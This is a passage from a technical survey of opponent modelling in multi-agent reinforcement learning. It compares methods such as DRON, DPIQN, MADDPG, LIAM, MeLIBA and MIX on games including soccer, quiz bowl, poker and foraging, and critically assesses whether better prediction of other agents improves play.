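The opponent followed hand-written rules and chose one of two modes at random before each game. In attack mode it beat a random player in 99.86% of games, taking about ten steps on average. In defence mode it only protected its own goal. It won 32% of games against the random player in this mode and drew 58%. DRON's opponent network received hand-designed statistics, such as how often the opponent had approached the agent, avoided it or headed for either goal.

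Over the last ten rounds of evaluation, plain deep Q-learning (DQN) averaged a reward of 0.616, DRON-concat 0.660 and DRON-MoE 0.675. He et al. also tested the agents against each mode separately, along with two DQN agents each trained against only one mode. The last column below averages the two modes equally.

| Agent | Against attack | Against defence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, trained on attack only | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
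| DQN, trained on defence only | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |
| DQN, trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| DRON-concat | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.684 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |

All of DRON's advantage over plain DQN comes from games against the attacker. Against the defender, both versions of DRON scored slightly lower than DQN. He et al. conclude that training against a mixture of the two modes confused plain DQN, while DRON came close to the best achievable reward against both.

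DRON may instead have helped mainly by making a good all-round policy easier to learn, which would fit its steadier learning curves. The DQN agent that trained only against attackers never learned to tell the modes apart, yet it averaged 0.689, at least as good as either version of DRON. An agent that identified the mode perfectly and used the right specialist each time would average about 0.70, so knowing the mode would add only about 0.01 in this game. Plain DQN did worse because it failed to find a good all-round policy, even though one existed.

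### DRON at quiz bowl

Knowing the opponent matters in quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question word by word and may buzz in before it ends. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. An agent can wait for easier clues against a slow opponent, but must risk answering early against a fast one.

He and colleagues used recorded buzzes from 3,610 human players, most of them from an online quiz site. One network guessed the answer from the words so far, and the reinforcement learner decided when to buzz. DRON's opponent network received the number of questions the opponent had answered, its average buzzing position and its error rate. An agent that ignored opponents and buzzed as soon as it was confident averaged 0.80 points per question. Plain DQN averaged 0.95, DRON-concat 1.04 and DRON-MoE 1.29.

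The difference was large against players who buzzed in the last quarter of the question. Against them, DQN lost 1.01 points on average, while DRON-concat gained 0.81 and DRON-MoE gained 0.56. DQN had adapted to the most common players, who buzzed in the second quarter, and it buzzed too early against slower players. Against the slowest group, it buzzed early with a wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 22% for DRON-MoE. The opponents were recordings and could not change their timing in response to the agent, so the experiment does not show whether DRON could keep up with players who adapt.

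Both versions of DRON are implicit models. He and colleagues also tried adding an explicit task, in which the opponent network had to predict the opponent's action as well. (In quiz bowl, it predicted how close the opponent was to buzzing.)

| Mean reward | Reward signal only | With action prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer, DRON-concat | 0.660 | 0.672 |
| Soccer, DRON-MoE | 0.675 | 0.664 |
| Quiz bowl, DRON-concat | 1.04 | 1.34 |
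| Quiz bowl, DRON-MoE | 1.29 | 1.00 |

Action prediction helped DRON-concat and hurt DRON-MoE in both games. The differences in soccer are small, but in quiz bowl prediction raised DRON-concat's score from well below DRON-MoE's to slightly above DRON-MoE's best. He et al. suggest that DRON-MoE had already grouped opponents in a way that suited its Q-values, and that predicting actions pushed it towards a different grouping. Predicting the opponent's general type, such as early or late buzzer, did not change DRON-MoE's quiz bowl score of 1.29.

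### DPIQN: learning policy features from images

To use DRON, someone must know which statistics about the opponent are worth collecting. Hong, Su and colleagues (2018) removed that requirement in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their network, DPIQN, learns what to extract from the last 12 images of the playing field.

DPIQN first processes the frames with a convolutional network, the standard kind for images. The network's output goes into two branches, one producing state features h_Q and the other producing "policy features" h_PI. A small additional layer predicts the other agent's next action from h_PI, and training on this prediction makes h_PI encode information about that agent's behaviour. DPIQN then multiplies h_Q and h_PI element by element and computes the ego agent's Q-values from the product. A policy feature near zero suppresses the matching state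 feature, so the same position can have different values against different opponents.

The recurrent version, DRPIQN, receives one image at a time and uses a memory layer to accumulate evidence. Hong and colleagues designed it for cases where a few frames do not show what the other agent is doing. Both versions need the other agent's true actions during training but not during play.

The total loss is

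L = λ L_Q + L_PI, with λ = 1/√L_PI

where L_Q is the usual Q-learning loss and L_PI is the log-likelihood loss for predicting the action. When predictions are no better than a uniform guess among five actions, L_PI is 1.61 and λ is 0.79. When L_PI has fallen to 0.1, λ is 3.2, and at 0.01 it is 10. Training therefore concentrates on the other agent at first and shifts towards the Q-values as prediction improves. With an opponent that truly randomises, L_PI stays high, so the shift never fully happens, however good the model is.

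Hong and colleagues used a soccer game very similar to DRON's, again with an opponent that picked attack or defence before each game. After 2 million steps of training, DQN averaged −0.063 and a recurrent DQN 0.028, while DPIQN and DRPIQN both averaged 0.999. A plain DQN trained only against the defender learned to beat it, scoring 0.959, but lost every game against the attacker.

Hong and colleagues' own ablation weakens this evidence for action prediction. They trained DPIQN with and without the prediction loss and the adaptive weight λ, and all the variants ended training with an average reward of about 0.8. (Training rewards are lower than test rewards because the agent makes random exploratory moves.) The full version reached that reward much faster, with a steadier Q-learning loss. Without the prediction loss, DPIQN is an implicit model with the same branches and the same multiplication,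 and it still ended with a much higher reward than plain DQN. In this game, explicit prediction sped up learning, but the design of the network accounts for most of the final advantage.

### Teammates and opponents that change policy

Hong and colleagues also ran two-on-two games, in which the ego agent had one rule-based teammate and two rule-based opponents. Different versions of the network predicted the actions of the opponents, the teammate, or both. In training, every player kept the same mode for the whole game. In some tests, either the opponents or the teammate picked a new mode at random every 4 to 10 steps.

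| Agent and whose actions it predicts | Fixed modes | Opponents switch | Teammate switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIQN, both | 0.761 | 0.501 | 0.645 |
| DPIQN, opponents | 0.645 | 0.488 | 0.535 |
| DPIQN, teammate | 0.233 | 0.076 | 0.189 |
| DRPIQN, both | 0.695 | 0.534 | 0.565 |
| DRPIQN, opponents | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| DRPIQN, teammate | 0.854 | 0.625 | 0.695 |

With fixed modes, plain DQN averaged −0.152 and its recurrent version −0.031. Every DPIQN and DRPIQN agent lost some reward when others switched modes, and switching opponents reduced it more than a switching teammate. Hong and colleagues noticed that with an unpredictable teammate, the agent tended to go for goal alone. In the one-on-one game, switching opponents reduced DPIQN's average from 0.999 to 0.909 and DRPIQN's to 0.947.

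The agents therefore coped fairly well with changes they had not seen in training. But the switching tests did not include plain DQN, so we cannot tell from them whether action prediction was the reason. The results also give no simple rule about whom to predict, since predicting only the teammate worked worst for DPIQN and best for DRPIQN. There is only one figure for each version, so some of these differences may be due to luck in training.

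In another experiment, the teammate was a DQN agent that learned during training, so its policy kept changing. The DPIQN agent predicted only this teammate's actions, and its team averaged 0.829. A team of two DQN agents averaged 0.529, and a team whose ego agent used fingerprints (covered in a later section) averaged 0.555. The DPIQN agent scored in only 32% of games, compared with 59% for the DQN agent that replaced it, but its team drew far less often. Hong and colleagues saw the DPIQN agent run forward to support its teammate's attacks, but the teammate never did the same for it.

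### MADDPG: approximate copies of other agents' policies

DRON and DPIQN use what they infer about others to choose actions. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used predicted actions only to train the critic. Their algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), gives every agent a centralised critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x contains information about the state, such as all the agents' observations. The critic learns to match the target

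y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′)

where a₁′ to aₙ′ are the actions that the agents' policies would choose in the next situation. The replay memory cannot supply these actions, because the ones it holds came from older policies. Agent i therefore has to know the other agents' policies, which is easy when one team trains all of them in a simulator and impossible when it doesn't.

For the second case, Lowe and colleagues let each agent learn its own approximate copy of every other agent's policy, so the number of copies rises quickly with the number of agents. Agent i trains its copy μ̂ⱼ of agent j's policy by minimising

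L = −E[ log μ̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) + λ H(μ̂ⱼ) ]

where E is an average over recorded observations oⱼ and actions aⱼ. The log term is the same log-likelihood loss as before. H is the entropy of the copy's prediction, which is zero when the copy is certain of one action and largest when it considers all actions equally likely. Subtracting λH from the loss rewards the copy for staying uncertain. The reward is slight: Lowe and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so with five actions it can never exceed 0.0016.

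Before each critic update, the agent trains its copies of the other agents' policies for one step on the latest samples, so that they track the current policies. It feeds the copies' log-probabilities for each action into the critic instead of sampling a single action. Training a copy requires the other agent's observations as well as its actions, so this variant still needs information that an adversary would not normally share.

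Lowe and colleagues tested the copies in a cooperative communication game. A stationary speaker observes which of three coloured landmarks is the target and signals to a listener, which has to move to the target but isn't shown which one it is. The listener has to learn what the signals mean while the speaker is still learning to produce them. With access to the true policies, MADDPG's listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for the same learning method without centralised critics.

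The agents' copies of each other's policies were inaccurate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, was fairly large between the speaker's copy of the listener and the listener's real policy. Training with the copies still reached the same success rate as training with the true policies and took about as long, possibly because errors in a copy affect only the estimated value of the next step, while the reward in the target is always real. This result comes from one cooperative game with two agents. In a competitive game, misjudging an opponent might harm a learner's performance more.

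### Action prediction as an auxiliary task

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019) distinguish two possible benefits of predicting another agent's actions. The agent can use the prediction itself, and learning to predict can improve the network's internal features even if the agent never uses the prediction. In the second case, prediction serves as an auxiliary task, which a network learns alongside its main objective. They started from A3C, an algorithm in which many parallel copies of an agent play at once and jointly train one policy and one value estimate, without the replay memory that DQN uses.

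Their simpler design, AMS-A3C, adds an output that predicts the other agent's action. All the earlier layers serve the policy, the value estimate and the prediction together, but the prediction does not feed into the policy. The other design, AMF-A3C, follows DPIQN and multiplies learned policy features into the layers that compute the policy and value. With N other agents, both designs minimise

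L = L_A3C + (1/N) Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood loss for agent i's actions and λᵢ sets its importance.

In the cooperative test, two agents had to stand on either side of an object, pick it up and carry it to a goal by moving in the same direction. The ego agent's teammate followed a fixed but partly random policy. A "hesitant" teammate moved randomly with a bias towards the object and then the goal, and a "stubborn" one kept to a certain route once it was holding the object. A3C and the two new designs performed alike for the first 30,000 episodes. After that, both new designs earned more reward than A3C and varied less between runs. With the hesitant teammate, A3C's reward fell as training went on. AMS-A3C's lead became statistically significant after 60,000 episodes with the hesitant teammate and 90,000 with the stubborn one.

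The weight λ made little difference with the hesitant teammate. With the stubborn teammate, a small weight of 0.1, or one that shrank quickly from 1, worked best. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suspect that this teammate was easier to learn, so the network gained little from further training to predict it.

The competitive test was a two-player version of Pommerman, a game in which players place bombs to destroy walls and each other, against the game's standard rule-based player. Training took 6 million games, or about three days on 50 parallel workers. AMS-A3C significantly outperformed A3C after 3.5 million games, and AMF-A3C did so after 5.5 million. Both learned to block the opponent's path so that it stood in the flames of a bomb, which A3C never learned to do.

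AMS-A3C did at least as well as AMF-A3C by these measures, although its policy never received the prediction or any features used only for prediction. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better shared features. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues credit accurate modelling for the improvement, but they report rewards without measuring prediction accuracy. None of the other agents in these tests was learning, so the experiments provide little evidence about non-stationarity.

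### Does better prediction lead to better play?

A more accurate model of an opponent can lead to a worse decision, although the case for action prediction assumes that accuracy improves decisions. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 45% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 30%. The best response is paper, which earns 0.15 per round. One predictor assigns these actions probabilities of 42%, 22% and 36%. Its expected log-likelihood loss is only 1.08, but it slightly overestimates scissors, so the agent plays rock and earns 0.05. Another predictor assigns 80%, 10% and 10%. Its loss is 1.37, worse than a uniform guess, but the agent plays paper and earns 0.15. The loss penalises errors in the predicted probabilities whether or not they affect the agent's choice.

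The loss also gives most weight to frequent situations. A soccer player may spend most of a game walking across an empty field, where its moves are easy to predict and hardly matter, and only a few steps fighting for the ball.

Prediction can also interfere with the main task. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues added outputs that predicted opponents' actions, opponents' observations, future states and future rewards to a standard reinforcement learner. They tested it as prey chased by three predators. The extra outputs helped when the prey could see only nearby predators, but not when it could always see all of them. One likely reason is that the extra training helped the network represent what the prey could not see. The researchers also suspect that the different objectives required conflicting changes to the shared layers. Their more elaborate design, which trains a separate encoder for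 each kind of prediction, helped in both versions of the game. Opponent modelling can therefore still be useful when every opponent is visible, but simply adding prediction tasks may not be enough.

The accuracy of a prediction can also correlate with reward even when learning to predict something else would help more. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that the accuracy of a team's reward predictions closely tracked its performance, but learning to predict motion helped the team more. The paper attributes this to reward prediction largely repeating what the critic already learns. Together, the auxiliary tasks still improved performance by 16% on average.

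*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained some language-model agents to predict the true next observation in text-based environments and others to predict a mismatched one. Across three settings, the mismatch lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but the share of tasks solved at the first attempt changed by at most 2.75 percentage points. The result shows that a gain from prediction training need not depend on the predictions being right, though it applies to opponent modelling only by analogy, because these agents predicted their environment rather than other agents.

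Another approach is to train with a prediction and then remove it during play, as Petran and Edelkamp (2026) did with predicted destinations in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* Agents kept part of the advantage where training without the model was unstable, but lost most of it where training was already reliable. The same test on DPIQN or AMF-A3C would show how much their policies rely on what they infer about the other agent. It would not affect MADDPG or AMS-A3C, because their policies never receive a prediction.

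### What later methods changed

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues criticise DRON for its hand-designed inputs and for working only with DQN. Later methods still learn features from other agents' behaviour, but many train a short vector of these features to predict the next action. These methods often assume that the ego agent can watch its opponents' full behaviour during play. LIAM, which Papoudakis and colleagues used in their foraging experiments, needs the opponents' data only during training.

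Two methods from 2024 look further ahead than one move. OMG predicts a future state of the game instead of the next action, which its designers considered too short-sighted a target. OMIS still predicts actions, but it does so with a pre-trained transformer, the type of network behind language models, and feeds the predictions into a search that plays out possible continuations before the agent moves.

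## Summarising another agent's behaviour in a learned vector

The ego agent can keep a running summary of how another agent behaves, rather than only predicting its next action. At each step t, an encoder network compresses the history of the episode into an embedding zₜ, a short vector of between two and 128 numbers in the experiments below. A decoder network then uses the embedding to predict something about the other agent, such as its action. Training both networks to reduce the decoder's errors makes the embedding carry information about the other agent. The ego agent's policy, π(a | oₜ, zₜ), takes the embedding as an extra input, so it can respond differently to two opponents in the same position. The decoder is needed only during training.

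The designer has to choose what the encoder receives. Observed behaviour worked much better than network weights for poker in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study compressed randomly initialised poker-playing networks into embeddings, then used a linear formula to predict from each embedding the network's average winnings against a random player. Embeddings of the weights did no better than guessing the average for all networks. Embeddings of recorded play reduced the squared error by 71–72% in Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and by 28–32% in the larger Leduc poker. A complete table of each policy's action probabilities, with 2,808 entries, reduced the error in Leduc poker by only 22%.

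The training target also affects what an embedding is good for. One of their encoders, trained only to tell players apart, produced embeddings that identified the right player out of 500 in 58% of cases from new Leduc games. Another, trained to predict players' actions as well, identified the right player in only 39% of cases but predicted winnings better. The two encoders also had different architectures, so the training target may not explain the whole difference.

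### LIAM: inferring what the other agent sees and does

LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), by Papoudakis and colleagues, uses a recurrent encoder that receives only the ego agent's own observations and past actions. The decoder then reconstructs the other agent's current observation and action. Over an episode of H steps, the two networks minimise

L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ô₋₁ − o₋₁)² − log π̂(a₋₁ | zₜ) ]

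where o₋₁ and a₋₁ are the other agent's true observation and action at step t, ô₋₁ is the reconstructed observation and π̂ gives the predicted action probabilities. The other agent's data appear only in this loss, as the correct answers. After training there is no loss to compute, so the ego agent can play using nothing but its own observations and actions. The policy trains at the same time, but its reward signal does not alter the encoder.

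One of the test games shows why it helps to reconstruct observations as well as actions. Two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages, but the meaning of a message depends on the sender's policy. The partner observes the ego agent's colour, so the encoder has to infer that colour to reconstruct the partner's observation.

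In one episode, the ego agent was red. At first the decoder gave red, green and blue values of about 0.3 each. By step 7 it gave blue the highest value, and the agent set off towards the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how its partner reacted. After the tenth exchange the decoder gave red the highest value, and the agent changed course. Across many episodes, the decoder identified both the colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

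Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM in foraging and in a predator-prey game, each time against ten fixed policies. They compared it with a version whose encoder received the other agents' true observations and actions during play, and with a recurrent policy that had no decoder. In all three games, LIAM's average return was closer to the fully informed version's than to the recurrent policy's. LIAM also beat a network trained to identify which of the ten policies it was facing. This classifier worked well in the colour game, where the policies use clearly different messages, but could not tell the policies apart in the other two games.

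Removing either of the decoder's two targets lowered LIAM's returns in the colour game. LIAM also requires the other agent's actions to affect what the ego agent observes. If they don't, the embedding can represent only an average of the possible opponents. Camera images would also be difficult to handle, because a decoder that reconstructs every pixel would mostly learn to reconstruct irrelevant ones.

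*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) applies the same design to network security, where a defender rarely has access to an attacker's observations. It computes an embedding of the attacker from the defender's recent observations and actions, then uses the embedding to train the defender's policy.

### MeLIBA: lasting character and current state

LIAM's experiments assume that the other agent's action depends only on its current observation, but many agents also react to earlier events in the game. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents MeLIBA, which is designed for such agents. MeLIBA gives each opponent two embeddings, one for its "character", which stays the same throughout the game, and one for its "mental state", which can change at every step. The decoder predicts the opponent's actions for the rest of the game. Unlike LIAM,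 MeLIBA assumes that the ego agent can see the full state and the other agents' actions during play.

MeLIBA's encoder also represents uncertainty, by outputting a mean and a variance for every number in the two embeddings. The policy receives both. When the variance is large, the policy can choose an action that reveals more about the opponent, if the information is likely to gain more reward later than the action gives up now.

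Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in a repeated game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first earns 8 and the second earns 0. If both swerve, each earns 1, and if both go straight, each loses 1. The opponent was one of three programs, which swerve after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. Against the second program, the ego agent can swerve twice, earning 0 each time, and then go straight to earn 8. Against the third, the same sequence ends in a crash. The ego agent therefore needs to know which program it faces and how many times in a row it has just swerved.

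The researchers limited each embedding to a single number so that they could inspect it. The character number separated the three programs, and the mental-state number tracked the number of swerves. A version of MeLIBA with only the character embedding could not solve the game.

MeLIBA averaged about 10.1 points in Treasure Hunt, a cooperative game in which two agents carry coloured coins to matching banks, and the versions with one embedding did equally well. One kind of partner alternated between colours, but a single embedding could store both the partner's type and the last coin it had collected, which was enough to predict its next target.

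### Doing without other agents' data

Training LIAM requires the other agents' observations and actions, which a competitor is unlikely to provide. Fang, Zheng and Wang (2023) removed this requirement in *Fact-based Agent modeling for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FAM, predicts the ego agent's own next observation and reward from its current observation, its action and the embedding. Both outcomes depend partly on what the others did, so the embedding can improve the prediction by representing their behaviour. LIAM's outputs also grow in proportion to the number of agents, while FAM's decoder stays the same size.

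All the agents in FAM's tests learned at the same time, which is harder than facing fixed policies. In one test, five agents had to spread out over five landmarks, each seeing only the two nearest agents and the three nearest landmarks. FAM's average return was −25.5, compared with −26.2 for independent agents trained with PPO, the policy-learning algorithm FAM also uses. But the standard deviations were above 8, and FAM's agents occupied slightly fewer landmarks (4.45 against 4.56). FAM had a clearer advantage when seven predators chased three faster prey, earning more than every alternative.

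LIAM scored only −35.2 in the landmark test, but this is weak evidence about its embeddings because it ran on an older algorithm, A2C, which scored −34.6 without any agent modelling. Papoudakis and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using A2C throughout. LIAM earned more than VariBad, which, like FAM, predicts the ego agent's own observations and rewards. A version of LIAM that reconstructed only the ego agent's own data had the lowest return of the variants they tried. Other agents' data therefore seem worth using in training when they are available, and FAM is an option when they are not.

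### TransAM: a transformer as the encoder

A recurrent encoder has to keep any information it may use later in its memory, while a transformer can directly compare any steps in its window of recent history. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a transformer to process the ego agent's observations, actions and rewards, and keeps LIAM's two reconstruction targets.

TransAM matched or exceeded an "oracle" agent in four environments: predator-prey, foraging, a three-agent landmark game and the two-player cooking game Overcooked. The oracle received the other agents' observations and actions during play. LIAM performed similarly, so the transformer improved returns only modestly.

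More accurate predictions did not reliably bring higher returns. A method called PEL, which had to imitate other agents' policies and tell them apart, predicted actions at least as accurately as TransAM in three of the four games. Yet it had the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM's predictions were less accurate than PEL's, and it earned much more. Wallace and colleagues also changed parts of TransAM in the landmark game:

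| Version of TransAM | Return | Accuracy of predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one input | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Average of all steps' embeddings instead of the latest | −49.37 | 61.7% |
| Decoder predicts actions only | −49.93 | 72.1% |

The full version had the highest accuracy and the highest return, but the least accurate version did not have the lowest return. A drop of 24 percentage points in accuracy reduced return by only 0.61.

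### MIX: combining four prediction targets

All these methods fix the decoder's target in advance. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the right target depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next action matters, while in chess a player also needs to anticipate positions several moves ahead. Their method, MIX (Mixer of Intention eXperts), trains four encoders and learns how to combine them.

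Each encoder is recurrent and receives the ego agent's observations and previous actions. One learns to predict the opponents' next actions, another their current observations, and a third the game state one or two steps later. The fourth predicts the ego agent's total reward over a horizon that ranges from two steps in foraging and Kuhn poker to ten in football. As in LIAM, only training requires the opponents' data.

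The reward encoder learns by matching instead of estimating a number directly. Its loss is

L = −log [ exp(f(zₜ, Rₜ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(zₜ, Rⱼ)/τ) ]

Here Rₜ is the reward total that followed step t, and the sum runs over the reward totals of all steps in a training batch. The function f scores how well an embedding matches a reward total, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. With four steps in the batch and equal scores, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the correct match's score divided by τ is 2 higher than the others, the loss falls to 0.34. In predator-prey, an encoder trained to minimise the squared error of its reward estimate did noticeably worse.

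MIX then converts the four embeddings to vectors e₁, …, e₄ of equal length and combines them:

z = Σₖ wₖ ⊙ eₖ, with [w₁, …, w₄] = softmax( g(e₁, …, e₄) )

Here ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and g is the gating layer. The DRON-MoE gate described earlier gives each expert a single weight, whereas MIX's gate gives each expert a separate weight for every element of the vector, so one element can come mostly from the reward encoder and another mostly from the observation encoder. The gate is trained with the policy to increase the ego agent's reward, but this training does not change the encoders, so each encoder learns only its own prediction task.

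### Tests against familiar and new opponents

The researchers compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG (which encodes a future state of the game) and PPO without opponent modelling. All used the same policy-learning algorithm and embedding size. There were four games:

- In Kuhn poker, each episode had 33 to 50 hands against one opponent. The players saw each other's cards after each hand.
- In predator-prey, the ego agent was the prey and saw only nearby predators. It gained a point for touching exactly one predator and lost a point for touching several.
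- In foraging, two agents on a 9×9 grid could see everything.
- In football, the ego agent tried to score against six players controlled by the game's built-in AI, again with everything visible.

The poker opponents followed hand-written strategies. For predator-prey and foraging, the researchers trained several sets of opponents, encouraging more diversity in some sets than in others. They tested the agents against the opponents from training and, except in football, against new ones.

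| Game | Best against familiar opponents | Best against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | MIX and LIAM | MIX and LIAM |
| Predator-prey | MIX | MIX, with noisier results |
| Foraging | MIX, level with OMG when opponents were less diverse | MIX, but OMG slightly ahead when nothing encouraged diversity |
| Football | MIX | Not tested |

OMG did worse than no opponent modelling at all in predator-prey when the opponents came from the set with no added diversity. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute this to OMG having to reconstruct the whole future state, which the prey cannot see enough to do. But OMG also fell behind in football, where everything is visible, so partial observability is not its only problem. The researchers suggest it performs poorly in more complicated games. LIAM did well at poker but struggled in predator-prey and foraging. The gaps between methods generally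 widened as the opponents became more diverse.

The researchers also trained policies on one encoder at a time. Predicting rewards worked best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in poker, where the opponents' observations and future states were better targets. An opponent's observation in poker includes its hidden card, which is information the ego agent needs. Predicting actions was generally weak but highly competitive in football. Each of the four targets did badly in at least one game. MIX matched or beat the best single encoder in every game except poker, where it did slightly worse than the observation encoder.

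All methods generally earned less against new opponents, although these were fairly similar in kind to the familiar ones. The possible poker strategies fall into six regions, each with its own winning counter-strategy. The researchers drew one new opponent from each region, so the ego agent had to recognise new versions of six known types. In the other two games, the new opponents came from the same training procedure as the old ones. The results show that the embeddings generalise to some opponents not seen in training, but an opponent built by someone else could be much less familiar.

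MIX's four encoders take more computation than one, but their extra capacity does not explain its results, at least in the two settings the researchers checked. MIX still came first in predator-prey after they enlarged the other methods' encoders to match its size, and in foraging after they shrank MIX's encoders.

### Would a recurrent policy do as well?

A recurrent policy already summarises the past in its memory, so it could learn to recognise the opponent without a decoder if doing so raises its reward. In LIAM's tests, the recurrent baseline performed worse than LIAM in all three games, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed.

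Zintgraf and colleagues compared MeLIBA with RL², a recurrent policy trained on reward alone. Both quickly learned the best strategy in the game of chicken, but in Treasure Hunt RL² scored 7.7 and MeLIBA 10.1. To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to identify the partner's type from each network's internal state, which it did accurately for MeLIBA but only partly for RL². They suspect that RL² also failed to use the information it did have. Reward is an indirect guide to the partner's type in Treasure Hunt, because the type affects reward only through a long chain of choices about which coins to collect.

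A separate embedding can also go unused. Petran and Edelkamp warn that the much larger set of features a network extracts from a map easily drowns out a short vector.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for leaving out a separate opponent model. Its agents played 100-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed policies that remembered only the previous round. Without being told which kind of opponent they faced, the agents learned to work out its strategy during a game and adapt to it. Pairs of learning agents came to cooperate.

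Two algorithms produced this result. One trains a model to predict all actions, observations and rewards, which includes predicting the opponent. The other, A2C, learns from reward alone, and its success shows that neither a decoder nor a prediction loss is always necessary. The setting was favourable, though, because five probabilities completely describe each fixed opponent and the agents see every move it makes.

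When the researchers told these learning agents who their opponent was, by supplying the fixed opponents' probabilities and labelling the other learners, the learning agents ended up betraying each other. They no longer had to adapt during a game, and according to Weis and colleagues, this adaptation lets each agent push the other towards cooperation. Better information about an opponent can therefore leave both sides worse off when both are learning.

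### Are the auxiliary losses enough?

MIX's advantage could also come from its extra training tasks rather than from how it uses the embeddings. The researchers tested this with two simpler agents. One was an ordinary PPO agent with MIX's four predictions as auxiliary tasks (the previous section described its predator-prey results). The other had a single recurrent encoder, trained on all four predictions at once, with as many parameters as MIX's four encoders combined. MIX beat both agents in foraging and football. In predator-prey, the single encoder improved on plain PPO when the prey's view was limited, but not when the prey could see every predator. MIX remained ahead in both versions.

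The researchers suspect that tasks conflict in the PPO agent, and such a conflict would affect the single encoder too. How MIX combines its encoders also matters. In foraging, MIX did better than both a version that joined the four embeddings end to end and a version that had to pick one encoder at each step.

These comparisons address the objection about auxiliary losses better than the one about recurrence. The plain PPO agent has no memory, and the single recurrent encoder learns from prediction tasks. The study does not include a recurrent policy that learns from reward alone, like RL² or LIAM's baseline, so it cannot show how much such a policy would narrow MIX's lead.

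### Why identity matters when everything is visible

An ego agent that sees the whole state knows where every agent is but not what the others will do next. In Treasure Hunt, a partner standing between a red coin and a blue one looks the same whether it collects only red coins or only blue ones. The ego agent should head for the colour its partner will leave, but it can only infer that colour from the partner's earlier choices. A policy that receives only the current state therefore has to choose the same way for both partners.

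Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues checked whether MIX's embeddings contain this kind of information. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes to identify the opponent from the embedding and tested it on 400 others. They ran the same test on an encoder with random weights, because even an untrained recurrent network mixes past observations into its memory, and a classifier may be able to extract the opponent's identity from them. In poker, predator-prey and foraging, the classifier identified the opponent more accurately from MIX's embedding than from the random encoder's. It also did better with the embedding from the reward encoder alone, although that encoder's training target contains no direct information about the opponent. In poker, the classifier did hardly better than chance with the random encoder, so nearly all the information there came from training.

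MIX also earned more reward than plain PPO in all three games where the ego agent could see everything: foraging, football and the fully visible version of predator-prey. In football, all six players follow the same built-in program in every match, so MIX's advantage must come from something other than recognising different opponents, such as better predictions of how a known opponent will move. Foraging gives the clearest evidence that recognising opponents helps, because the opponents differ, the whole grid is visible and the embedding distinguishes between them.

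## Inferring another agent's goal

A goal is an outcome an agent tries to bring about, such as reaching a certain square or collecting coins of one colour. It often stays fixed while the agent's actions vary, and many sequences of actions can achieve it. In *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, Yu, Jiang and Lu give the example of an opponent who can walk from (0, 0) to (2, 2) on a grid by six routes of four steps each. For a destination five squares across and five up, there are 252 shortest routes. A model that predicts the destination has to identify only one square, instead of spreading its probability over all these routes as it would if it predicted every move.

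### When the goal is enough

Knowing the opponent's goal is enough if the ego agent's best response is the same however the opponent pursues it. For example, if there are two pieces of food and the opponent is certain to reach its chosen piece first, the ego agent should go to the other piece, whichever route the opponent takes. But to intercept the opponent on its way to (2, 2), the ego agent also needs to predict where the opponent will be along the way. An opponent that picks one of the six routes at random will be at (1, 1) after two steps with probability 2/3, and at (0, 2) or (2, 0) with probability 1/6 each.

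Knowing an opponent's goal does not help in rock-paper-scissors, because every opponent wants to win. The unconditional cooperator and the grim player described earlier could both be aiming for mutual cooperation, yet the best responses to them are opposite.

When knowing the opponent's goal is enough, it can also make learning faster. Yu and colleagues tested this on an 11×11 grid with two rewards, each of which went to whichever agent arrived first. One learner received the opponent's true goal as input, and another received the opponent's true next action. After 100,000 training steps, the learner given the goal had useful values for more of the grid than the other learner, but after 10 million steps their values were similar. Neither learner had to infer anything, so the experiment measures only the benefit of knowing a goal.

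The benefit depends on having few possible goals. If an opponent has n actions at each of k steps and every sequence leads to a different state, there are n(nᵏ − 1)/(n − 1) pairs of a state and an opponent action. With |G| possible goals, all at the end of the sequence, there are at most k|G| pairs of a state and a goal. For four actions and five steps, there are 1,364 action pairs and 5|G| goal pairs, so the goal table is smaller only if there are at most 272 goals. If all 1,024 end states were separate goals, the goal table would be nearly four times as large as the action table.

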